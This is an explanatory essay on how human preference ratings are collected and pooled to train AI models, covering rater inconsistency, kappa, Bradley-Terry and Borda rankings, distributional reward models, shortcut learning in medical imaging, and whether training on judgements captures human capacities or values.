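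Finally, people who understand a question the same way, and have thought about it, may still disagree. Two raters can agree on what a joke about a politician's religion means but disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it.

### Telling the causes apart

To find out why raters are inconsistent or disagree, a developer has to ask some questions repeatedly, in different forms and to different groups.

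| Cause | Same item again | Same item in other words | Comparison across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answer changes, even on obvious items | Answer changes | No clear pattern |
| Non-attitude | Answer changes, though obvious items come out right | Answer changes | No clear pattern |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable if the setting stays the same | Answer moves with the wording | Depends on what each group notices |
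| Different readings | Stable | Stable, unless the new words settle the meaning | Groups differ on items where the readings diverge |
| Difference of view | Stable | Stable | People differ in line with their other opinions |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Someone forming a preference on the spot may answer the same question differently at another time, for instance because a news story has brought another consideration to mind.

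*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. In its example of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Rewording a question takes more care than repeating it because the new version must mean the same thing. For example, changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second requirement.

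Neither test detects raters who interpret a word differently, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be perfectly consistent. To find such differences, test designers look for items on which groups differ even though they agree elsewhere. If two groups score most answers alike but one scores the sympathetic answers 20 points higher, the groups may be interpreting "helpful" differently, or they may disagree about what a chatbot is for. Interviews can help to show which explanation is right. Replacing "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and kindness can also help, because a disagreement about the word should then mostly disappear.

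### What an agreement statistic shows

Developers more often calculate an agreement statistic, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two raters, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when each person rates only some of them.

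Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give an example in which the correction makes a large difference. They treated two classifiers as the raters. Each decided which of 7,795 questions were too controversial for a company's chatbot to answer. Both classifiers let 6,720 questions through and both flagged 64, so they agreed on 87.0% of them. But one flagged only 1.1% of the questions and the other 13.5%. If they had flagged questions at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 85.7% of the time, because both let most questions through. Kappa is therefore

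(0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857) = 0.013 / 0.143 ≈ 0.09

The low kappa doesn't show why the two classifiers disagreed. The stricter one flagged 64 of the 87 questions that the lenient one flagged, where chance would give about 12, so they seem to have applied much the same criteria with different thresholds. Two classifiers with unrelated criteria for controversy could also have produced a low kappa, but a developer would need a different remedy for them.

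A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their raters to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would accept.

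Kraus and Kroll conclude that how developers treat disagreement should depend on the task. If raters are counting how often "Susan" appears in a document, a different count is a mistake. If they are identifying sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own experience, and developers should keep the differences. This distinction is sensible, but it classifies whole tasks, and a single task can produce all five kinds of variation. When 80 people judged 50 of the questions on which the two classifiers had disagreed, alpha was only 0.21. They were deciding whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer, so some of them probably disagreed and others probably misunderstood the instructions, and alpha doesn't separate the two.

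### How often raters contradict themselves

Few datasets contain the repeated items that would settle such questions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The researchers chose many of the requests because people were likely to disagree about them.

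In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, each pair scored by one person. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game.

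The 19.9% probably overstates how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had matching answers as well as matching prompts, and the same model wrote both answers in only 44. Where the answers differed, the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix to the paper gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a set of 43,933 pairs.

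The researchers sorted the 44 strictest cases by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting and the geocache.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- Four looked like confusion or inattention. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored this 47 and 1.
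- One seemed to be a real opinion that had not yet settled.

These proportions are weak evidence. The sample is small, and because it contains only contradictions, it can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content when they sorted the cases. They judged that nobody could have a preference about greetings and thanks, so all 18 such cases were classed as non-attitudes. Some of these may have been slips of the slider, and others reactions to an earlier part of the conversation. The whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so most of the repeats were probably minutes apart, whereas Converse's respondents had months to change their minds.

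PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for three pairs that they judged to be the same request in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the paired ratings and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Such instability matters more when it shifts the average rating. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. In the reactor pair, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Most of the large changes must have gone in the same direction, and adding more raters would not remove the 15-point difference. The two reactor requests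 may not be quite equivalent, since one emphasises ignoring alarms and the other raising the power output. If they are equivalent, a model trained on these ratings would learn to treat one wording of a dangerous request as less serious than the other.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. For this test, the researchers measured inconsistency differently. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of the same rater's scores across a random set of requests. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

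That measure can penalise good judgement. A rater might give a harm score of 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details. These scores vary widely within the theme of privacy because the requests differ in seriousness. A rater who gives every privacy request a 90 has a ratio of 0. Raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements more lenient, but it may also mean that lenient raters distinguish more finely between mild and serious requests.

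The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the reported details. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Only the sum, 28 of 150 or 18.7%, comes close to the reported figure, so removing the inconsistent raters seems to have changed just 11.3% of verdicts. The smaller figure still shows that the choice of raters affects borderline verdicts when only five people vote. It doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering raters improves a trained model.

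Ghafouri and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that random errors average out, which is true of the software pair but not of the reactor pair. Another is that the raters were inattentive. The researchers reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the type of content, which inattention alone would not explain.

The most serious objection is that statisticians already have richer noise models. Some, such as Dawid–Skene, give each rater separate error rates, and others also allow for item effects. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could describe the patterns, but argue that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. They say a developer should drop a non-attitude, interpret a constructed preference with its wording in mind, and rewrite a question that people read in different ways. They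 are right about the remedies, but that is no reason to reject the noise models. A model that includes wording effects could measure them well if the data contained reworded items. Current datasets mostly lack the repetition that both approaches need.

### What pooling does to real disagreement

Pooling raters' choices can produce a surprising result even when every rater is careful and consistent. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to his brother. Answer A gives frank advice, answer B gives the reasons for and against, and answer C declines to comment. Of the raters, 60% prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% think a chatbot should stay out of family matters, so they prefer B to C and C to A.

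| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frank advice) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (both sides) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (no comment) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Answer A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on equal numbers of each comparison nevertheless ranks B first. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, and B has the most wins. If C scores 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. The model has only one score per answer, so it can't represent both the unanimous preference for B over C and the narrow preference for A over each of the others.

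Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and all pairs sampled equally, the Bradley–Terry formula always ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their position on each ballot. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, the same totals as in the table. The proof covers anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is and what instructions they had. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every way of training on people's preferences contains a voting rule, whether or not the developer chose one.

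B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But if raters had compared only A and B, A would have won. In RLHF, raters usually compare whatever answers the chatbot happened to write, so an answer that nobody would want can change which of two good ones wins.

The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but organised users might if their choices trained a chatbot they cared about.

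Pooling people's choices also loses the strength of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, a net benefit, but training removes it because 80% of users prefer an answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average value from choices alone, however many it has. Pooling gives the same ranking as the average if people's values vary around the average in the same random pattern for every answer. That may be roughly true when the variation comes from small rating mistakes, but it is false for a grant that matters greatly to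 a minority of users.

### Keeping the whole spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores instead of one. The simpler version gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. Training makes the standard deviation larger for answers on which raters' choices conflict.

They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Their measure of how much of the variation the answers explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, but 0.53 for the two together. The reward model had therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria without being told which one each rater had used.

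A developer can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary reward model ranks A higher. A cautious one compares the 1st percentiles, about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, and ranks B higher because its score there is 0.3 and A's is −5.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this rule to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for their best cautious model. The cautious model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

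But the spread doesn't show why raters differ, since careless choices widen it as much as sincere disagreement does. Caution also gives great weight to whoever dislikes an answer most. This is useful when the answer explains how to build a weapon but harmful when it mentions the Pell Grant. Opinions of the grant answer vary widely, which would give a cautious developer an extra reason to leave it out.

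### Modelling individuals and groups

Another option is to predict each person's judgements separately. Li and colleagues showed language models 100 of a PluriHarms rater's scores and had them predict the same person's other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. When the examples showed average ratings instead, they were off by 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 with no examples. Individuals' ratings therefore have some regularity that averaging hides.

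This method needs many ratings from each person, and most chatbot users never rate anything. It also assumes that people have stable opinions, so it would learn noise from non-attitudes. A developer may not want to personalise judgements of harm at all, since a user shouldn't get more help with a dangerous request just because they see nothing wrong with it.

Modelling groups of raters takes less data from each person than modelling individuals. DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and PRISM both include ratings from a varied pool of people and details of their backgrounds, so developers can compare groups. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But the traits Li and colleagues measured, including moral values and empathy, together explained only 2.3% of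 the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation lies between requests. Even so, the average judgement among women will usually reveal little about an individual woman's view, and Li and colleagues warn that such results could be used to stereotype people.

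### Choosing a jury

A developer who needs a single verdict can instead choose whose judgements count. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater in a dataset would answer and the developer specifies the make-up of a jury. Suppose 85% of the people a comment targets find it hateful, as do 35% of everyone else. If the targeted group makes up a fifth of the raters, 45% of all raters call the comment hateful, so a majority vote leaves it online. A jury drawn half from each group would remove it, because 60% would call it hateful.

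Kraus and Kroll used a simpler kind of jury to decide between their two classifiers. They surveyed people who resembled the chatbot's expected users. These were fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80 who had a university degree and lived in one of six countries. Most of the answers favoured the stricter classifier, so the researchers recommended it.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the jury, and a developer who knows how different groups vote can determine the verdict by choosing the jurors. A rule such as "represent the population" limits this freedom but is hard to follow. Kirk and colleagues included samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity, but even these departed somewhat from recent census figures, and PRISM as a whole overrepresents white, Western and educated people and includes only English speakers. A jury matched to the census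 also represents people's opinions only as far as demographic traits predict them, and in PluriHarms those traits predicted very little.

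## Whether training on judgements captures a human capacity

When a model has learned to match the judgements of the people its developer chose, it is natural to say that it can do what they do. A capacity is the ability to judge well across a range of cases, including new ones, and to tell when one cannot judge. A radiologist with the capacity to find collapsed lungs can find them on X-rays from a hospital she has never visited, and she sends back any that are too blurred to read.

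The argument that training transfers such a capacity runs roughly as follows:

1. The model gives the same answers as people on cases like those it was trained on.
2. It also does so on cases that differ from its training data.
3. It makes mistakes where people make them.
4. It is unsure where people are unsure.
5. A model that does all this has the capacity that people have.

A model can meet the definition without making the same mistakes as people. A chess program, for example, can play chess even though it plays better than any person and goes wrong in different positions. But similar mistakes support the claim that a model has captured the human capacity, because they suggest that it judges in something like the way people do. If it does, its judgements are more likely to keep matching people's in untested cases.

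### Familiar cases and changed ones

A model can match people's answers for the wrong reason. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of neural networks share one cause, shortcut learning, in which the network finds a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Animals and students do this too. In one well-known case, rats in a maze seemed to distinguish walls by slight differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but they were actually smelling the paint.

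Medical images contain many such cues. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains among the documented examples. Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain, and 100 X-rays of healthy lungs without one. A model that detects only drains will classify 180 of the 200 X-rays correctly, or 90%. It will miss all 20 untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Every label is correct, so more careful labelling would not help.

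Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a network learns shortcuts. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of knee disease, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. The X-rays may carry traces of the clinic, the equipment and the patient's background, which can correlate with diet, whereas the knee itself presumably doesn't show whether someone eats beans. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

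Researchers can test which rule a model follows by changing one thing in a case and leaving the rest alone. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper, used software of the same name to add one disease to each of a set of chest X-rays that showed none, then compared models' outputs before and after. In existing models, adding one disease also raised the scores for others. Even a model trained with the software gave higher scores for pneumonia when the researchers added oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. Some of this may be reasonable, since the two can look alike on an X-ray, and the software may also alter more than it should. But a test on unaltered pictures would not have revealed the problem. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that the risk is growing as developers build medical tools on large pretrained models, because a shortcut in such a model can pass into many tools.

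General-purpose models seem to cope better with unfamiliar pictures than they used to. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared descriptions of pictures by older vision-language models and recent multimodal ones. All the models recognised objects well in COCO's everyday scenes, but the older ones made significantly more recognition errors on a second dataset, CSB, so a developer who tested them only on COCO would have overestimated them. These errors became less frequent over time, and the recent models seldom left out relevant things they had recognised. They still made some odd mistakes, such as a Gemini model mistaking a lamp for a second gun. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better judgement of new cases, because recent models have trained on so many pictures that few cases are new to them.

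### Similar mistakes

Two judges who are nearly always right will agree on most cases, whatever methods they use. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore treats the few errors as the most informative cases. Its measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge was right or wrong.

Suppose a person and a model each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 81 pictures and both wrong on about one, so their results would match on 82%. If they actually share five of their ten mistakes, their results match on 90 pictures, and

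error consistency = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

In the original comparisons, image classifiers were highly consistent with one another, even when their designs differed, but their consistency with people was little better than chance. In 2021, some of the same researchers reported that consistency with people often improved when the training data grew at least tenfold, although a substantial difference remained.

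Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers used to report these values without margins of error, which can be wide. In the example above, one more shared mistake would raise the result from 0.44 to 0.56. When Klein and colleagues re-examined earlier results, the general difference between people and machines remained, but many differences between vision models were not statistically significant. They also relate the measure to the probability that one judge copies the other. The two numbers are the same when both judges are equally accurate, so a model that copied the person's answers 44% of the time and otherwise answered independently would be expected to score 0.44.

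There are still few picture-by-picture comparisons between people and the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, so the difference may have narrowed since. The measure also ignores what the mistakes were, so a person who calls a wolf a husky and a model that calls it a fire engine count as matching.

A model that makes the same mistakes as people may not judge as they do, because it may only have learned the errors in their labels. Human-like behaviour also does not always come from training on human judgements, since some networks match people's similarity judgements without being trained on them.

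### Similar doubt

Datasets rarely record raters' doubt, which makes it hard for a model to learn. Training on the soft labels of CIFAR-10H made networks less confident when they were wrong. But soft labels show disagreement between people, and fifty people can disagree about a picture even when each is quite sure. Raters who couldn't tell what a picture showed also had to guess, and the guess was counted as a vote. Christiano and colleagues left a comparison out of the training data when raters in their experiments could not compare the two clips.

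Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients eat refried beans. A radiologist asked to do this would reply that an X-ray can't show it, but the networks had no such option and produced a prediction for every knee. A developer can add a "cannot tell" answer and collect examples of people using it. The model would then learn which familiar pictures people decline to judge, but it might still answer confidently when it is given a new kind of unreadable picture.

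### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Agreement with people is the only available standard for many tasks. When the true answer becomes known later, researchers can compare a person's judgements with those of a model of that person, and the model's are sometimes more accurate.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists' task was to tell the two apart by rating how psychotic each patient's profile looked, based on 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg then fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses.

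The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The lens model equation shows how this can happen. It divides both the judge's ratings and the true outcomes into a part that a linear formula can predict from the available scores and a remainder that it can't:

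*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes.
- *R*ₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. It is low if the judge is inconsistent or uses the scores in a way that no linear formula can express.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
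- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge notices something true that neither formula contains.

The equation has no other terms because each remainder is uncorrelated with any linear formula's output from the same scores. The formula fitted to the judge has no remainder, so its correlation with the outcomes is *G* · *R*ₑ.

Suppose *G* is 0.7, *R*ₑ is 0.6 and *R*ₛ is 0.8. If *C* is 0, the judge scores 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, while the formula scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The formula scores higher because it applies the judge's policy without tiredness or distraction. If *C* is 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, which raises the judge's score to 0.432, above the formula's. The two are equal when *C* is 0.175. Copying a judge this way removes the judge's noise, but also whatever the judge sees beyond the formula. The copy keeps regular errors,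 so if a psychologist always gives one score too much weight, the formula will too.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist, but the formula fitted to it scored only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could remove little more, and it left out a remainder with a *C* of 0.13. Averaging also helps to explain how AligNet's models could score above the agreement among people.

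Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from weather forecasting to predicting bankruptcies. The formulas beat the judges on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is not reliably different from zero. But clinicians who estimated people's IQ from a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, beat their own formulas by 0.14 to 0.17. Students beat theirs by 0.19, so long experience was not needed to pick up whatever the formulas missed on that task.

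### What the judge contributes to the formula

If the formula works because it captures the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by choosing weights at random, except that each score still counted in the right direction. He also tried weighting every score equally.

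| What people predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' marks (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' marks (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

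The numbers are average correlations with the true outcomes. Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights overall, and equal weights did better on every task. The success of the fitted formulas is therefore poor evidence that they capture an expert's special way of weighing information. They may work mainly because they add up relevant scores consistently.

Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what information to look for but poor at combining it. In a study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did.

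A formula of this kind can't examine a biopsy, just as Goldberg's formulas couldn't interview a patient. They outperformed people at the last step of a judgement, after someone or something had turned the case into numbers. A rubric divides the work in the same way when a person applies it and a program adds up the scores. The articulability gap measures something similar to what these formulas leave out.

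A neural network can learn far more complicated rules than a linear formula and can take the image itself as input, so it can keep much of what the formula would lose. But it can't learn how a doctor responds to evidence it never receives, such as the way a patient walks into the room.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A network trained on one group's judgements may also learn something that another group of experts has overlooked. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which Hill and colleagues later used. Radiologists usually grade the severity of arthritis on such X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago with white British patients. Black patients in the study reported much more pain than other patients, even when their X-rays had the same grade. More of their pain may have come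 from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from problems inside it that the grades didn't reflect.

The researchers trained the network mainly to predict the pain each patient reported on a 100-point questionnaire scale. They used the radiologists' grades and 18 other recorded features as secondary targets, to steer the network towards medically relevant parts of the X-ray. They tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not trained on.

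Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The difference was 9.7 points after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' grades, and 6.1 points after they adjusted for the network's predictions instead. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the difference and the predictions for 43%, which means that a good deal of the unexplained pain corresponded to visible features of the knee.

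As a check on their method, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, and it explained 87% of the variation in them. The same pictures and design could thus produce either a close copy of the radiologists' grading, including its omissions, or a measure of what that grading had left out, depending on whether the researchers trained the network mainly on the radiologists' grades or on the patients' answers. When they left Black patients out of the training data, the predictions of the network trained on patients' answers reduced the racial difference 2.3 times as much as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

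Since a network can predict bean-eating from the same collection of X-rays, this result could also rest on a shortcut. The researchers had adjusted for the clinic, body mass, age and several other factors, and the predictions still tracked pain. When they trained the network at four clinics and tested it at the fifth, it explained 13% of the variation in pain on average, compared with 10% for the grades. It also accounted for 31% of the racial difference, compared with 7% for the grades. These checks make a simple shortcut unlikely, but the researchers could not say which features of the knee the network uses. Even in the main test, it left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. They estimated that using its predictions in place of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they did not test whether those patients would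 benefit.

Training on judgements can produce a new capacity as well as copy an existing one. Neither the patients nor the radiologists had the ability that this network acquired. The patients knew how much their knees hurt but could not read an X-ray, and the radiologists could read X-rays but did not grade the features that went with the pain.

### Whether performance is all there is to capture

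On the functional view, having a capacity just means being able to perform in the right way. If a network reads old and new X-rays as well as a radiologist does, and rejects the unreadable ones, it can read X-rays, however it learned to. People apply much the same standard to one another. Examiners pass a trainee radiologist because of her readings, without checking how her brain produces them.

This standard is stricter than it sounds, because it covers cases that nobody has tested yet. A network that only looks for chest drains fails it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, says that predicting whether people eat refried beans from X-rays of their knees should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. The result shows that this network was not judging knees in any useful sense. It doesn't rule out that another network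 could, just as the rats in the maze don't rule out colour vision in other animals.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say. It would perform faultlessly, but Block thought that all its intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies. The same might be true of a network that had merely stored its raters' answers. A defender of the functional view can respond that nobody could build such a machine, because the list would be impossibly long, and that anything small enough to build must work out most of its answers from something more general. But a defender who says this concedes that it matters how a system reaches its answers, at least as evidence of what it will do next.

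Other philosophers think that outputs leave out part of the capacity. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished habits, in which people repeat what they did before, from intelligent abilities, in which they keep learning from what they have done. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), grants that computers are good at "reckoning", or skilled calculation, but reserves "judgment" for someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for doing so. A radiologist who learns that she missed a tumour looks at the image again, asks her colleagues about it and changes how she reads the next one. She also signs her reports and has to defend them. A file of her past labels doesn't record this learning or accountability.

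Learning from mistakes seems to be part of the capacity, because a judge who never learns will gradually get worse as hospitals buy new scanners and new diseases appear. Counting learning as part of the capacity is compatible with the functional view, since researchers can test for it by correcting a system and seeing whether it improves. A network with fixed weights will repeat its mistake until its developers retrain it, so for now much of the ability to learn from mistakes belongs to the developers.

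Responsibility is harder to count as part of the skill. A retired radiologist can still read an X-ray, even though she no longer answers to anyone for her readings. Responsibility matters because it gives patients a reason to rely on the skill. A doctor who may have to defend a diagnosis has a reason to check it, and a patient harmed by the diagnosis knows who is accountable. A hospital that replaced its radiologist with an equally accurate network would keep the skill but would need someone else to answer for the diagnoses.

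## Whether training on judgements captures human values

Researchers can test whether a model has a capacity by checking how well it performs. Values are harder to test for, because two people can make the same choices for years while caring about different things. Developers nevertheless often describe training on preferences as a way to align a system with human values. The claim depends on three premises:

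1. People's values determine which outputs they prefer.
2. Their choices between outputs reveal those preferences.
3. A score fitted to the choices preserves what matters about the values behind them.

Unstable preferences and pooling cast doubt on the premise that choices reveal preferences. Even if every rater had stable preferences and reported them perfectly, the other two premises could be false.

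Whether training on judgements captures human values depends partly on what a value is, which researchers often don't define. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of value alignment, where they gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take a usable definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

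### One choice, two reasons

Suppose a user asks for a fake dismissal letter to prank a colleague. Answer A is the letter, and answer B is a suggestion to fill the colleague's office with balloons instead. Two raters both choose B. One thinks it is cruel to make a man believe he has lost his job, and the other worries that forging a company letter is illegal. The dataset records their choices but not their reasons.

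Now suppose that a simple reward model gives each prank a score based on two features:

reward = *c* × cruelty + *l* × illegality

The letter has a 1 for both features and the balloons have a 0 for both, so the choice depends only on the sum of *c* and *l*. Any weights that add up to −2 predict that raters will choose the balloons 88% of the time, so they all have the same loss. But different weights with this sum give different scores to other pranks, such as telling a nervous colleague that everyone laughed at her speech, or climbing into a closed park at night to hang a birthday banner.

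| Weights | Fake letter (cruel, illegal) | Lie about the speech (cruel, legal) | Banner in the park (kind, illegal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = −2, *l* = 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| *c* = 0, *l* = −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| *c* = −1, *l* = −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

More data can solve this particular problem. If the raters also judge the lie and the banner, they will disagree, and the developer will discover that they object to different things. But somebody first has to think of asking about those pranks. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about integrity. To find out whether a person values it, a researcher has to ask about cases such as telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, and anyone who knows to ask about those cases already has an idea of what integrity is. The possible comparisons are unlimited, so every dataset reflects its makers'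 view of what might matter.

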